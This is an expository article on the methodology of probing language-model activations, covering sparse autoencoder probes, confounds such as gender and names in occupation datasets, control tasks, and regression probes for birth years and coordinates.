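Other datasets had similar flaws. One latent identified three categories of news article with AUCs of about 0.99, apparently by responding to the length of the text. Another identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78, although its description mentions only strings of numbers.

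The 2023 Wikidata passages avoid the punctuation problem because they all end with a name. Their average lengths are also similar across the five collections, but passages about athletes and researchers, for example, could still differ in length within one collection. Experimenters could check by training a classifier on passage length alone. If it performs better than chance, they should match the lengths of positive and negative examples before interpreting a probe.

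The automatic descriptions of latents can be misleading too. The best latent for places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". For the Wikidata actor task, one latent had an AUC of 0.830 and a plausible description, which mentions well-known actors and other people in film. But this description suggests that the latent may also respond to fame or to cinema in general.

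### Do these tests measure the quality of an SAE?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objects to treating tests of this kind as evidence about how well SAEs decompose activations. He said this in a 2025 exchange with Neel Nanda, senior author of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, about related experiments by Nanda's team. In those experiments, SAE probes were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

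Marks argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly and completely into understandable concepts might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. He thought the experiments instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a small number of sensible concepts. If they don't, the result is evidence against interpretability methods more broadly, not against SAEs in particular. He still considered the negative results valuable.

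Nanda replied that these experiments were only one reason for his reduced confidence in SAEs. Other attempts to find practical uses had failed, SAEs had known defects such as missing concepts, and the few successes seemed niche. He also said he would have been content if SAE probes had performed almost as well as ordinary probes, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, or that harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model.

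*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a commentary on the 2025 study, defends practical tasks on similar grounds. It argues that without measurable improvement on something useful, researchers will find it hard to know whether they are getting better at understanding models.

Marks is right that we would learn little from a tie. If ordinary logistic regression already identifies politicians with an AUC of 0.981, even a perfect politician latent could hardly improve on it. Nanda's argument about gaps applies better to single latents. On the task of identifying basketball players, for example, the best latent had an AUC of 0.943, while logistic regression on all the activations had an AUC of 0.995.

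Another participant in the discussion suggested that such a gap could also arise because the model's concept differs slightly from the human label. The description of the basketball latent covers teams and basketball terms as well as players, so the latent may accurately represent basketball as a topic but do less well on a task about players. The same could be true of occupations, since a model's concept of "politician" may not match the one Wikidata's editors use.

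Marks accepts a different kind of test as fair, in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may use. The pruning experiment was similar, except that language models made the decisions. It produced small gains on two tasks and apparently failed on politicians, so it offers SAEs little support even by his standard. But it isn't a strong test, because it covered only three tasks and the descriptions were sometimes unreliable.

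### The tasks as a benchmark

Researchers now use the study's tasks to compare SAEs. *SAE Probes Benchmark*, a Python package also called sae-probes, runs them on any SAE that the common software library SAELens can load. It includes the balanced, scarce-data and imbalanced conditions, but not label noise or covariate shift. Researchers usually choose the balanced condition, often with 1 and 16 latents, and have published such results for new SAEs trained on the smaller model Gemma-2-2B.

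*SAEBench* (Karvonen et al., 2025) offers a broader set of tests and an online interface for comparing hundreds of public SAEs. Besides sparse probing, it tests, for example, whether SAEs help remove knowledge from a model, and whether a latent misses some cases of its concept because a narrower latent responds instead. Some researchers use both benchmarks on the same SAEs, taking probing scores from sae-probes and using SAEBench to score how well descriptions fit the latents.

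Probing scores from SAEBench and sae-probes aren't interchangeable, because SAEBench combines latents across all the tokens of a text, while sae-probes uses only the last token. For a Wikidata passage, SAEBench's method gives the probe direct access to words such as "Senator" anywhere before the name.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs had slightly better probing scores, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

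## When an occupation probe detects something else

A probe can predict people's occupations without detecting occupation, because occupation correlates with gender, country and century. Suppose that 80% of the politicians in a dataset are men, compared with 50% of everyone else, and that a probe for politicians responds only to gender, answering yes for every man and no for every woman. The counts below are invented.

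| | Men (probe answers yes) | Women (probe answers no) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 politicians | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| 5,000 other people | 2,500 | 2,500 | 50% |

The probe's *balanced accuracy*, the average of the two percentages in the last column, is 65%. Guessing would give 50%. In general, a probe of this kind reaches

balanced accuracy = 0.5 + (m_p − m_o) / 2

where m_p is the share of men among the politicians and m_o their share among the others. Its AUC is also 0.65, and its F1 is 0.37, compared with 0.29 for a probe that always answers yes.

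These scores are far below the AUC of 0.981 for politicians in the 2025 study of sparse autoencoders, so gender alone can't explain that result. But a probe can combine weak cues. With three cues as informative as gender, and unrelated to one another within each group, the AUC rises to 0.77. If a political title comes just before the name in 60% of the politician passages and 2% of the others, that one cue alone gives an AUC of 0.79.

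### Cues in and around the name

An occupation probe can pick up on nationality instead, as happened with the supposed hockey neuron that responded to Canada. It can also pick up on era, since most professional athletes and recording artists belong to the last 150 years, while politicians go back to antiquity. Names can be cues too, because a stage name suggests a singer. The most direct cues are words such as "Senator" or "shortstop" shortly before the name.

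Probing only the surname, as Gurnee and colleagues did, reduces the cues from first names but can't remove them, because attention carries information forward from earlier words. At "Hartwell", one attention head might bring in "female" from "Joan" or an earlier "she", and another "politics" from "Senator". Later layers process this together with whatever the model associates with the surname.

The first layer is an exception. In Pythia models, the attention and MLP parts of a layer work in parallel on the same input, so neurons at the surname can reflect earlier words only from the second layer on.

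A probe could also infer both gender and probable nationality from the word "Ivanova" alone, because it is the feminine form of a Russian surname.

### Occupation and gender in online biographies

The most detailed measurements of this problem use biographies whose occupation labels come from their own text rather than from Wikidata. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name, "is a" and a job title. The label comes from this first sentence, and a classifier has to predict it from the rest of the biography. The person's gender comes from the pronouns. The search produced 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers.

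Nobody has to match these names to a database, so two people with the same name can't cause a wrong label. But the dataset covers only people with an online biography in this form, and the label records how that biography describes them.

The simplest of the researchers' three classifiers, a logistic regression on the words in each text, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified. When the researchers removed first names, swapped words such as "he" and "she", and changed nothing else, 5.5% of this classifier's predictions changed, compared with 12.2% for a classifier that averages word vectors.

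The researchers then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" before training. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the gaps between men and women narrowed but did not close. To measure how much information about gender remained, they took equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations and trained classifiers to predict gender from the cleaned texts. Two of these classifiers were right 65.5% and 68.2% of the time. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" still indicated gender, and the researchers considered it infeasible to delete all the other words that correlate with gender because there are so many.

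They also found that removing a word only from the training data may not stop a classifier from using it. When tested on biographies containing "she", a neural classifier trained without the word gave it more weight than a version trained with it, probably because its pretrained word vectors already related "she" to words it had seen.

### Removing gender from a classifier

If a classifier relies on gender, researchers can try to remove that information from the model's activations. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested this with a training set in which gender perfectly predicted profession. The set, taken from the biographies above, contained only male professors and female nurses. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

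They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia 70M, averaged over all the tokens in each biography. Their method for repairing it, which they called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE latent contributes to the classifier's right answers on the training data, and keep the most influential ones. Here there were 67.
2. Have a person examine the texts on which each latent is most active and decide whether it is relevant to the profession. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, many of them because they simply detected gendered pronouns or names.
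3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero inside the language model.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased training set with those latents still at zero.

The table shows the share of professions predicted correctly on the balanced test set. The third and fourth columns are calculated from the published accuracies for profession and gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

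| Classifier | All | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant latents removed | 88.5% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 95.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed instead | 75.5% | 98.7% | 52.3% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

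The original classifier was 99% accurate on people like those in its training set but misclassified about three quarters of the others. A test set held out from the same biased data would not have revealed this failure. After removal and retraining, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although gender and profession were still confounded in its training labels.

The neuron row shows why the researchers used an SAE. They couldn't interpret the neurons well enough to judge them, so they used the balanced labels to pick the 55 that contributed most to predicting gender. Even with this unfair advantage, removing neurons helped much less. With the SAE latents, a person could recognise what the classifier was using, and Marks later described this kind of test as fair to SAEs.

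Gender, however, is unusually easy to recognise and reject. For a politician probe, it would be harder to decide whether a latent for elections is relevant, because it relates to politics but may reflect the topic of the passage rather than the person's occupation.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test on two larger models. To choose the latents faster, they fitted a sparse linear classifier to the latents of one layer and examined those with the largest weights. On the largest model this took 107 seconds instead of 908, not counting the time people spent interpreting latents. The table gives accuracy for profession on the balanced test set.

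| Model | Original | Gender latents removed | Removed, then retrained | Keyword method | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 61.9% | 90.5% | 94.2% | 83.3% | 93.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.6% | 77.5% | 95.1% | 90.1% | 95.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.8% | 81.5% | 96.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

The original problem was only slightly smaller in a model more than 100 times as large. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 4.1%. Retraining also mattered much more in the two Gemma models than in Pythia. SHIFT shows the same pattern, with accuracy on Gemma-2-9B rising from 77.1% to 96.0% after retraining.

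The keyword method, which Marks and colleagues had used as a comparison, doesn't require an SAE. The classifier receives only the similarity between a biography's activations and those for 20 words such as "hospital", "clinic", "tenure" and "dissertation". On Gemma-2-9B, this method came within about two points of the best result. Restricting a probe to concepts that clearly belong to the occupation may therefore work almost as well as finding and removing those that don't, at least for two occupations as different as these.

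*SAEBench*, by Karvonen and colleagues, automates the test by training a probe to predict gender, removing the latents that contribute most to that probe, and checking whether the profession classifier improves. This makes the test practical for comparing many SAEs, and *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it to evaluate combinations of them. But the automated version requires gender labels, so researchers have to know about the confound in advance, whereas in the original test a person could notice a confound that nobody had labelled.

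### Guessing facts from names

A biography gives a classifier many words to use, but a name alone can also be enough for a good guess. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) examined this in BERT, an early Google language model that fills gaps in sentences. The paper used LAMA, the test that turns facts into sentences with gaps, to ask BERT for the native language of French-speaking actors. BERT correctly gave French for Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and Albanian for Orane Demazis.

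BERT may also have guessed Marais's language, since Jean is a typical French name. To find out how much of BERT's score came from such guesses, the researchers removed questions in two stages. First they removed those whose answer is part of the name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. Then, for questions about birthplace, place of death, nationality and language, they asked BERT what each part of the person's name suggests. If the right answer was among BERT's top three for the first name or the surname, they deleted the question. This removed 56% of the questions about nationality and 58% of those about native language.

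| Model | All questions | Without answers in the name | Without either kind of helpful name |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | 29.2% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| BERT, larger version | 30.6% | 24.6% | 23.0% |
| Smaller BERT with entity vectors instead of names | 29.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |

The last row makes it less likely that BERT's scores fell because the remaining questions are harder. For that row, the researchers replaced each name with a vector derived from Wikipedia's text and links, which hides the name's spelling from BERT, and the score hardly fell. Most of the drop in BERT's score came from the first stage, but the second stage affected only a few of the many kinds of fact that the average covers.

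A name is much weaker evidence of occupation than of native language, and the name filter didn't cover occupation. Names can still affect an occupation probe indirectly, because a guess about nationality helps in guessing occupation where the two are correlated. The problem is more direct for a citizenship probe, since a name can suggest the label without any knowledge of the person.

### Control tasks

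One way to check a probe is to train it again on labels that can't reflect the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for parts of speech such as noun and verb. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs. "Ran" might always count as an adjective, for example. A probe can succeed only by memorising the label of each word. They define

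selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They used activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, and compared a linear probe with small neural networks.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

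The real accuracies are almost identical, but the large network could have reached its score mostly by memorising words. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave a slightly higher real accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). This is possibly because the first layer identifies each word more clearly, which makes memorising easier.

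That explanation also points to a weakness in control tasks, which rest on the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. If the activations make each word easy to identify, they help with the random task too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption after testing a probe that steers the language model with a learned prompt. The probe scored 74.5% on the control task, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

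For occupations, the equivalent control would give each name a random occupation and use it for all of that person's passages. This is useful when the same names occur in training and testing, because it shows how much a probe could gain by memorising them. If each name occurs only in training or only in testing, the control probe can't do better than chance, and selectivity adds no information beyond the original score.

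More importantly, selectivity doesn't detect spurious correlations. The gender-only probe at the start of this section has a balanced accuracy of 65% on the real labels. On random labels it would get about 50%, because randomly assigned occupations are unrelated to gender. Its selectivity is therefore a respectable 15 points. For an occupation dataset, then, high selectivity isn't enough to show that the activations encode occupation, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes it as a sign that they encode the probed property.

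A better control preserves only the suspected confound's relationship to the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one on a different problem. Its probes take an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning and predict whether inserting it elsewhere will help the model recover an answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position and trains a control probe on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes had a higher AUC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

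The same method works for gender. In the invented dataset, researchers would randomly reassign the men's 800 "politician" labels among all 3,300 men, and the women's 200 among all 2,700 women. If each person has several passages, researchers should give all of that person's passages the same shuffled label. A probe that responds only to gender gets an AUC of 0.65 on both the real and the shuffled labels, so the difference is zero. Researchers can also shuffle within groups of the same gender, country and birth period if the groups are large enough, but the control covers only the confounds they include.

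### Changing one attribute at a time

Controls compare scores, but they don't test whether the activations a probe relies on carry occupation separately from gender. RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang, Wu and colleagues published in 2024, tests for this kind of separation by changing the activations. Suppose researchers think part of a model's activations carries a city's country. They run the model on Paris and Tokyo, replace that part of the activations for Paris with the values for Tokyo, and ask about Paris. The country should change to Japan, but answers about other attributes, such as the language spoken there, should stay the same. RAVEL's score is the average of how often the chosen attribute changes as intended and how often the others stay fixed.

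The benchmark also includes Nobel laureates, with attributes such as field, country of birth and gender. A similar test for a politician probe would swap activations along the probe's direction between a female senator and a male singer. If the model then described the senator as a singer but still called her "she", the direction would separate occupation from gender in this case. If only the pronoun changed, the probe would have detected gender rather than occupation.

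A change in both answers would be harder to interpret. The direction might encode both attributes, or the model might infer gender from the new occupation, for example after a change from "surgeon" to "nurse". The test also requires a model that can already answer the questions correctly, which excludes many obscure people.

### A procedure for an occupation dataset

Researchers can prevent some of these problems when they build the dataset and measure others before they interpret the probe's results. None of the five steps in the table is sufficient alone.

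| Step | Main cost | What can still mislead the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Balance each occupation by gender and birth period | Discarded people, including everyone without a recorded birth date | Nationality, fame, topic and type of document |
| Match each politician with a similar non-politician | More discarded people, especially from small countries | Political topics and any trait left out of the matching |
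| Train name-only and context-only baselines | Extra classifiers and sometimes another run of the language model | Every cue, since this step measures them without removing any |
| Remove telling words | A list made by hand, less natural text and another run of the model | Indirect clues that are not on the list |
| Test on new contexts | A second dataset with enough people in the rare groups | Cues that work in both contexts |

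A dataset is balanced by gender when the proportion of men is the same in every occupation, even if it isn't half, because gender then no longer helps to predict the label. In the invented dataset, researchers could keep all 1,000 politicians and discard 1,875 women from the other group, which would leave both groups 80% male. Equal numbers of men and women in both groups would mean discarding 600 politicians, who are already scarce. For baseball players, who are almost all recorded as male in Wikidata, comparing men with men may be the only practical choice.

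Adding birth period makes the groups much smaller. Six occupations, two genders and three periods make 36 combinations. If 6,000 passages were divided evenly, each combination would have about 167, from at least 56 people under a limit of three passages per name. The rarest combination limits the size of a balanced dataset. Researchers can keep more data by giving that combination's passages extra weight, but a few people then have a large influence on the probe.

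Matching extends the same idea to traits with too many values for a grid. For each politician, researchers look for a singer, athlete or journalist of the same gender, country and birth decade whose Wikipedia article has a similar number of views. Ideally the two passages also come from the same kind of document, so that a probe can't succeed by telling news reports from album reviews. Matching stops gender from helping to predict the label in this dataset, but it doesn't remove gender from the activations. De-Arteaga and colleagues could still predict gender from balanced and cleaned biographies.

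The two baselines show how well a classifier can do without the information under study. For the name-only baseline, researchers can train a simple classifier on the letters of people's names and test it on other people. The classifier contains no facts about anyone, so its score measures how well the form of a name predicts occupation. Running the bare name through the language model is a different test, because the activations may combine guesses based on the name's form with real information about the person. Another quick check in Pythia models is to probe the first layer's neurons at the surname, since those neurons have no access to the context.

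For the context-only baseline, researchers remove the name and train a classifier on the words before it. They should be careful about substituting another name. Schouten, Bloem and Vossen (2022), in *Probing the representations of named entities in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained a small version of BERT to classify news articles by topic and then replaced the names. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 78.4% with random tokens and to 76.0% with randomly chosen other names. The model could partly ignore the random tokens, but real names shifted its predictions towards other topics. In an occupation dataset, a substitute name could likewise introduce the occupation of the person it belongs to.

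If the context-only classifier has an AUC of 0.95 and the probe has 0.98, the probe's high score is weak evidence of what the model associates with the person. The probe could still be using the name rather than the context, since either one may be enough to predict the occupation. Pairing politicians' names with passages about singers, and the reverse, would show whether the probe's predictions follow the name or the text.

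When the context reveals too much about the occupation, researchers can delete titles, party names and words such as "elected" from both the training and the test passages. They must do this before running the language model, since attention can carry information from those words to the surname. The words with the largest weights in the context-only classifier are good first candidates for deletion. After deleting them, researchers should retrain that classifier to see how much information about the occupation remains in the context.

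The final test should deliberately break the remaining correlations. A probe trained on news reports could be tested on court opinions or encyclopedia articles, and one trained mostly on American politicians could be tested on people from other countries. As in the test with professors and nurses, the score for the worst group matters more than the average. That score is hard to estimate precisely when the group is rare. If a probe identifies 80% of female politicians in a test with only 50 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, and counting several passages about the same woman as separate cases would make the result look more certain than it is.

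## Birth years and coordinates as numeric labels

Birth years and coordinates are numbers, so a probe's prediction can be wrong but close, as when it dates the philosopher Karl Popper's birth to 1903 instead of 1902. Researchers therefore predict these labels with regression instead of the classification used for labels such as occupation. An early study that shaped this work, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), trained probes to predict locations and dates from names. Another, *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024), also tested whether changing a model's activations changes its answers. Both studies used models that are now old, and in 2026 two other researchers challenged what high scores on this task mean.

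### How regression changes the task

A regression probe uses the same weighted sum as a yes-or-no probe but doesn't convert it into a probability, so its prediction can be any number.

In *ridge regression*, training chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ wⱼ²

Here yᵢ is the recorded value for example i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, wⱼ is one of the probe's weights, and λ sets a penalty on large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. The usual score is

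R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of the recorded values. Perfect predictions score 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. For four people born in 1850, 1900, 1950 and 2000, a probe that is 10 years off for each has an R² of 0.97, and one that is 50 years off has an R² of 0.20.

With numeric labels, class imbalance becomes an uneven spread of values. Wikidata has far more people from recent centuries than from antiquity, and because R² is based on squared errors, a few ancient people can dominate the score. Suppose 980 people were born around 1900 and 20 around the year 0, with a standard deviation of 50 years in each group. A probe that only separates the two groups and predicts the average year for each has an R² of 0.97, although it can't distinguish someone born in 1850 from someone born in 1950. Researchers can limit the number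 of people per period, score each period separately, or report the median error in years alongside R².

Impossible-looking values also have more influence than they would in classification. Heinzerling and Inui's sample of death years includes Spock, the *Star Trek* character, who died in 2263 according to Wikidata. Keeping only items recorded as human would remove him.

### Maps and timelines in Llama 2

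Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets. Only the historical figures come from Wikidata, through the *Age dataset* of people who have died. Most of the places and all the artworks come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and the researchers kept only those whose articles had at least 5,000 views from 2018 to 2020.

The table gives the R² of ridge probes on three Llama 2 models, 60% of the way through the layers.

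| Dataset | Main source | Names | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | DBpedia | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | DBpedia, census data | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | City government | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | *Age dataset* | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | DBpedia | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
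| News headlines (publication date) | *New York Times* | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

To even out the dates, the researchers kept at most 350 historical figures per decade of death, choosing those with the lowest Wikidata identifiers as a rough sign of fame. The cap limits recent decades but doesn't add people to ancient ones. The dataset spans 300 decades, and at most 107 of them can contain the full 350 people.

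The model processed each name alone or after a short prompt, and the probe used the activations at the name's last token. Unlike in the occupation passages, the surrounding text can't reveal the answer, but the name still can. About a quarter of the world places had names such as "Dallas County, Iowa". The researchers rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe wouldn't use the activations at the name of a state, although attention can still carry information about "Iowa" to the last token.

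Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Small neural networks used as probes did little better than ridge regression, which suggests that a weighted sum is enough to recover most of the information. The Pythia models did much worse than Llama 2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on much less text, 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion.

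### Holding out countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the main objection to their own result. A model might have a separate feature for membership of each country and no map at all. A probe could then learn a typical latitude for each country:

latitude = c₁ × (in France) + c₂ × (in Japan) + …

Such a probe would place every French town at the centre of France. The geography would come from the training labels rather than from the model.

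To test this, the researchers left a whole block of data, such as a country or century, out of the probes' training and tested the probes on that block. They measured *proximity error*, which for each place is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random predictions score 0.5, and lower is better. The results below are for the 70-billion-parameter model.

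| Dataset | Block held out | Error with the block in training | Error with the block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

If the activations contained only separate country features, a probe trained without France would have learned nothing about the "in France" feature and could do no better than chance on French towns. The error of 0.164 rules out this simplest version of the objection. But the activations could still contain features for overlapping groups of countries, such as "in Europe" or "speaks a Romance language", which would place France near Spain and Italy without a map. The researchers acknowledge this possibility.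 They also found that probes tended to place a held-out country in the right direction but at the wrong distance, which they call weak evidence for a learned map.

The test is easier for dates. The training data usually includes the centuries just before and after a held-out one, so a probe can interpolate even if it has learned only a crude trend from early to late.

### Spelling and word associations

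The form of a name can suggest where a place is or when a person lived. To measure this, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained probes on the two- to four-letter sequences in the names, without a language model. Garg calls the resulting R² a *floor* and calculates how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the published probes covered:

share recovered = (probe R² − floor) / (1 − floor)

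| Dataset | Floor from spelling | Share recovered, 7B | Share recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Most of the original findings hold, but the New York result doesn't. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that large enough models could form detailed maps of individual cities, because the largest model did relatively well on New York. Its score of 0.36 is within the uncertainty of the spelling floor, so it may reflect only the boroughs and numbers that appear in place names. The floor for historical figures is high, so probes trained on Wikidata dates may also be picking up spelling. "Blanche of Castile", for example, sounds medieval even to someone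 who has never heard of her. A better classifier of spellings could raise these floors further.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested a stronger alternative, *static word vectors*, which give each word one fixed list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to occur near it. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the same places and historical figures. R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Barenholtz also reproduced the published Llama-2-7B scores almost exactly, so the dispute is about how to interpret them.

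Averaged word vectors can't distinguish two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also used vectors trained on Wikipedia, one for each article. These carry the associations of a particular person or place and did much better, though the comparison covers only names that have such a vector.

| Representation | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death | Median error for year of death |
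|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors have an advantage because somebody has already matched each name to the right article, whereas a language model has to identify who or what a name refers to. Even so, their results show that word associations are enough to reach an R² of 0.80 for year of death. Median error separates the methods better than R² does. For places, Llama's median error is less than a third of the article vectors'.

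Barenholtz also checked how much of a probe's score coarse groups could explain. Predicting the average position of each place's true country gives an R² of about 0.96, and predicting the average year for each person's true century gives 1.00 after rounding. Within a century, no probe ordered people well; for Llama-2-7B, the correlation between predicted and actual years of death was only 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that most of Llama's advantage over word vectors comes from placing items in the right country or century.

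For dates, however, a real but blurry timeline would produce almost the same result. Differences within centuries account for only 0.4% of the variation in year of death, while Llama's errors amount to 22%. If the errors are unrelated to when in the century a person died, the expected correlation is

√(0.004 / (0.004 + 0.22)) = 0.13

This is very close to the measured 0.12, so the poor ordering within centuries isn't evidence against a timeline. The objection is stronger for places, because the same calculation predicts correlations within countries of about 0.50 for latitude and 0.45 for longitude, but Llama's were 0.35 and 0.23.

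Barenholtz also subtracted from Llama's activations everything that a linear model could predict from a place's country. A new probe trained on the remainder still ordered places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The activations therefore contain some information about position within a country, even though the original probe used little of it.

Barenholtz also held out whole continents, a harder test than holding out countries. Every method did worse than predicting the average position of the held-out places. Barenholtz then divided the historical figures into five periods and held out one at a time. Llama reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero. These results are hard to interpret because a probe trained without Africa, for example, has to extrapolate. It could fail because the model has no map,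 or because the model's map is distorted and the probe wasn't trained on that part of it.

### Partial least squares

A ridge probe on Llama 2 has thousands of weights, so a high R² doesn't show whether the model represents birth years in only a few directions. Heinzerling and Inui tested how few activation directions are enough to predict a numeric property. They took six common numeric properties from an April 2022 Wikidata dump. For each property, they sampled 1,000 items from the top tenth by popularity, measured by a combination of links in Wikidata and the length of the Wikipedia article. When an item had several values for a property, they used the most common one.

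They asked the model a question such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and recorded the activations at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. They trained the regression to predict the model's answer rather than Wikidata's value. Errors in Wikidata therefore can't lower the score, but a high score doesn't mean that the model's answers are true.

Their method, *partial least squares* (PLS), builds a prediction from a few directions, called components:

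1. Subtract the average from each activation and from the answers.
2. Calculate how strongly each activation varies together with the answers (their covariance). These numbers, scaled to length 1, form the first direction.
3. Give each person a score by multiplying their activations by the direction and adding up the results. Fit a line that predicts the answer from the score.
4. Subtract what the score accounts for from both the activations and the answers.
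5. Repeat on what remains to find the next direction.

Suppose there are only two activations, with covariances of 30 and −40. The direction is (0.6, −0.8). A person whose activations are 2 above and 1 below average gets a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If each unit of the score corresponds to 25 years and the average year is 1900, the prediction is 1950. With a yes-or-no label, the first direction would weight each activation by the difference between the two groups' averages, which sparse probes also use to rank neurons.

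Principal component analysis, which Gurnee and Tegmark had used, instead finds the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not they relate to the label. According to Heinzerling and Inui, that approach needed 50 to 100 directions, while PLS needed 2 to 17. The table gives their results for Llama 2 13B, which has 5,120 activations per token in the residual stream.

| Property | Best R² | Components for the best R² | Components for 95% of it |
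|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year (P569) | 0.91 | 7 | 4 |
| Death year (P570) | 0.84 | 12 | 4 |
| Latitude (P625) | 0.82 | 10 | 5 |
| Longitude (P625) | 0.79 | 17 | 6 |
| Population (P1082) | 0.79 | 5 | 4 |
| Elevation (P2044) | 0.43 | 3 | 2 |

The smaller Llama 2, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B also needed only two to six components to reach 95% of their best scores. When the researchers shuffled the answers or used random activations, PLS found nothing predictive.

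### Moving an answer along a birth-year direction

None of these scores shows that a model uses the information. Gurnee and Tegmark ran a small test of this in Llama-2-7B. They took one neuron whose activity tracked release dates and fixed its activity at different values, which changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book.

Heinzerling and Inui tested it on 100 new items per property. They added a multiple of a PLS direction to the activations at and around the name in five neighbouring layers, then asked the model the question again. The multiples covered the range found in the training data, scaled to run from −1 to 1. The table shows how Llama 2 13B's answer for Popper, who was born in 1902, changed as they moved the activations along two of the directions.

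| Amount added | Component 1 | Component 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

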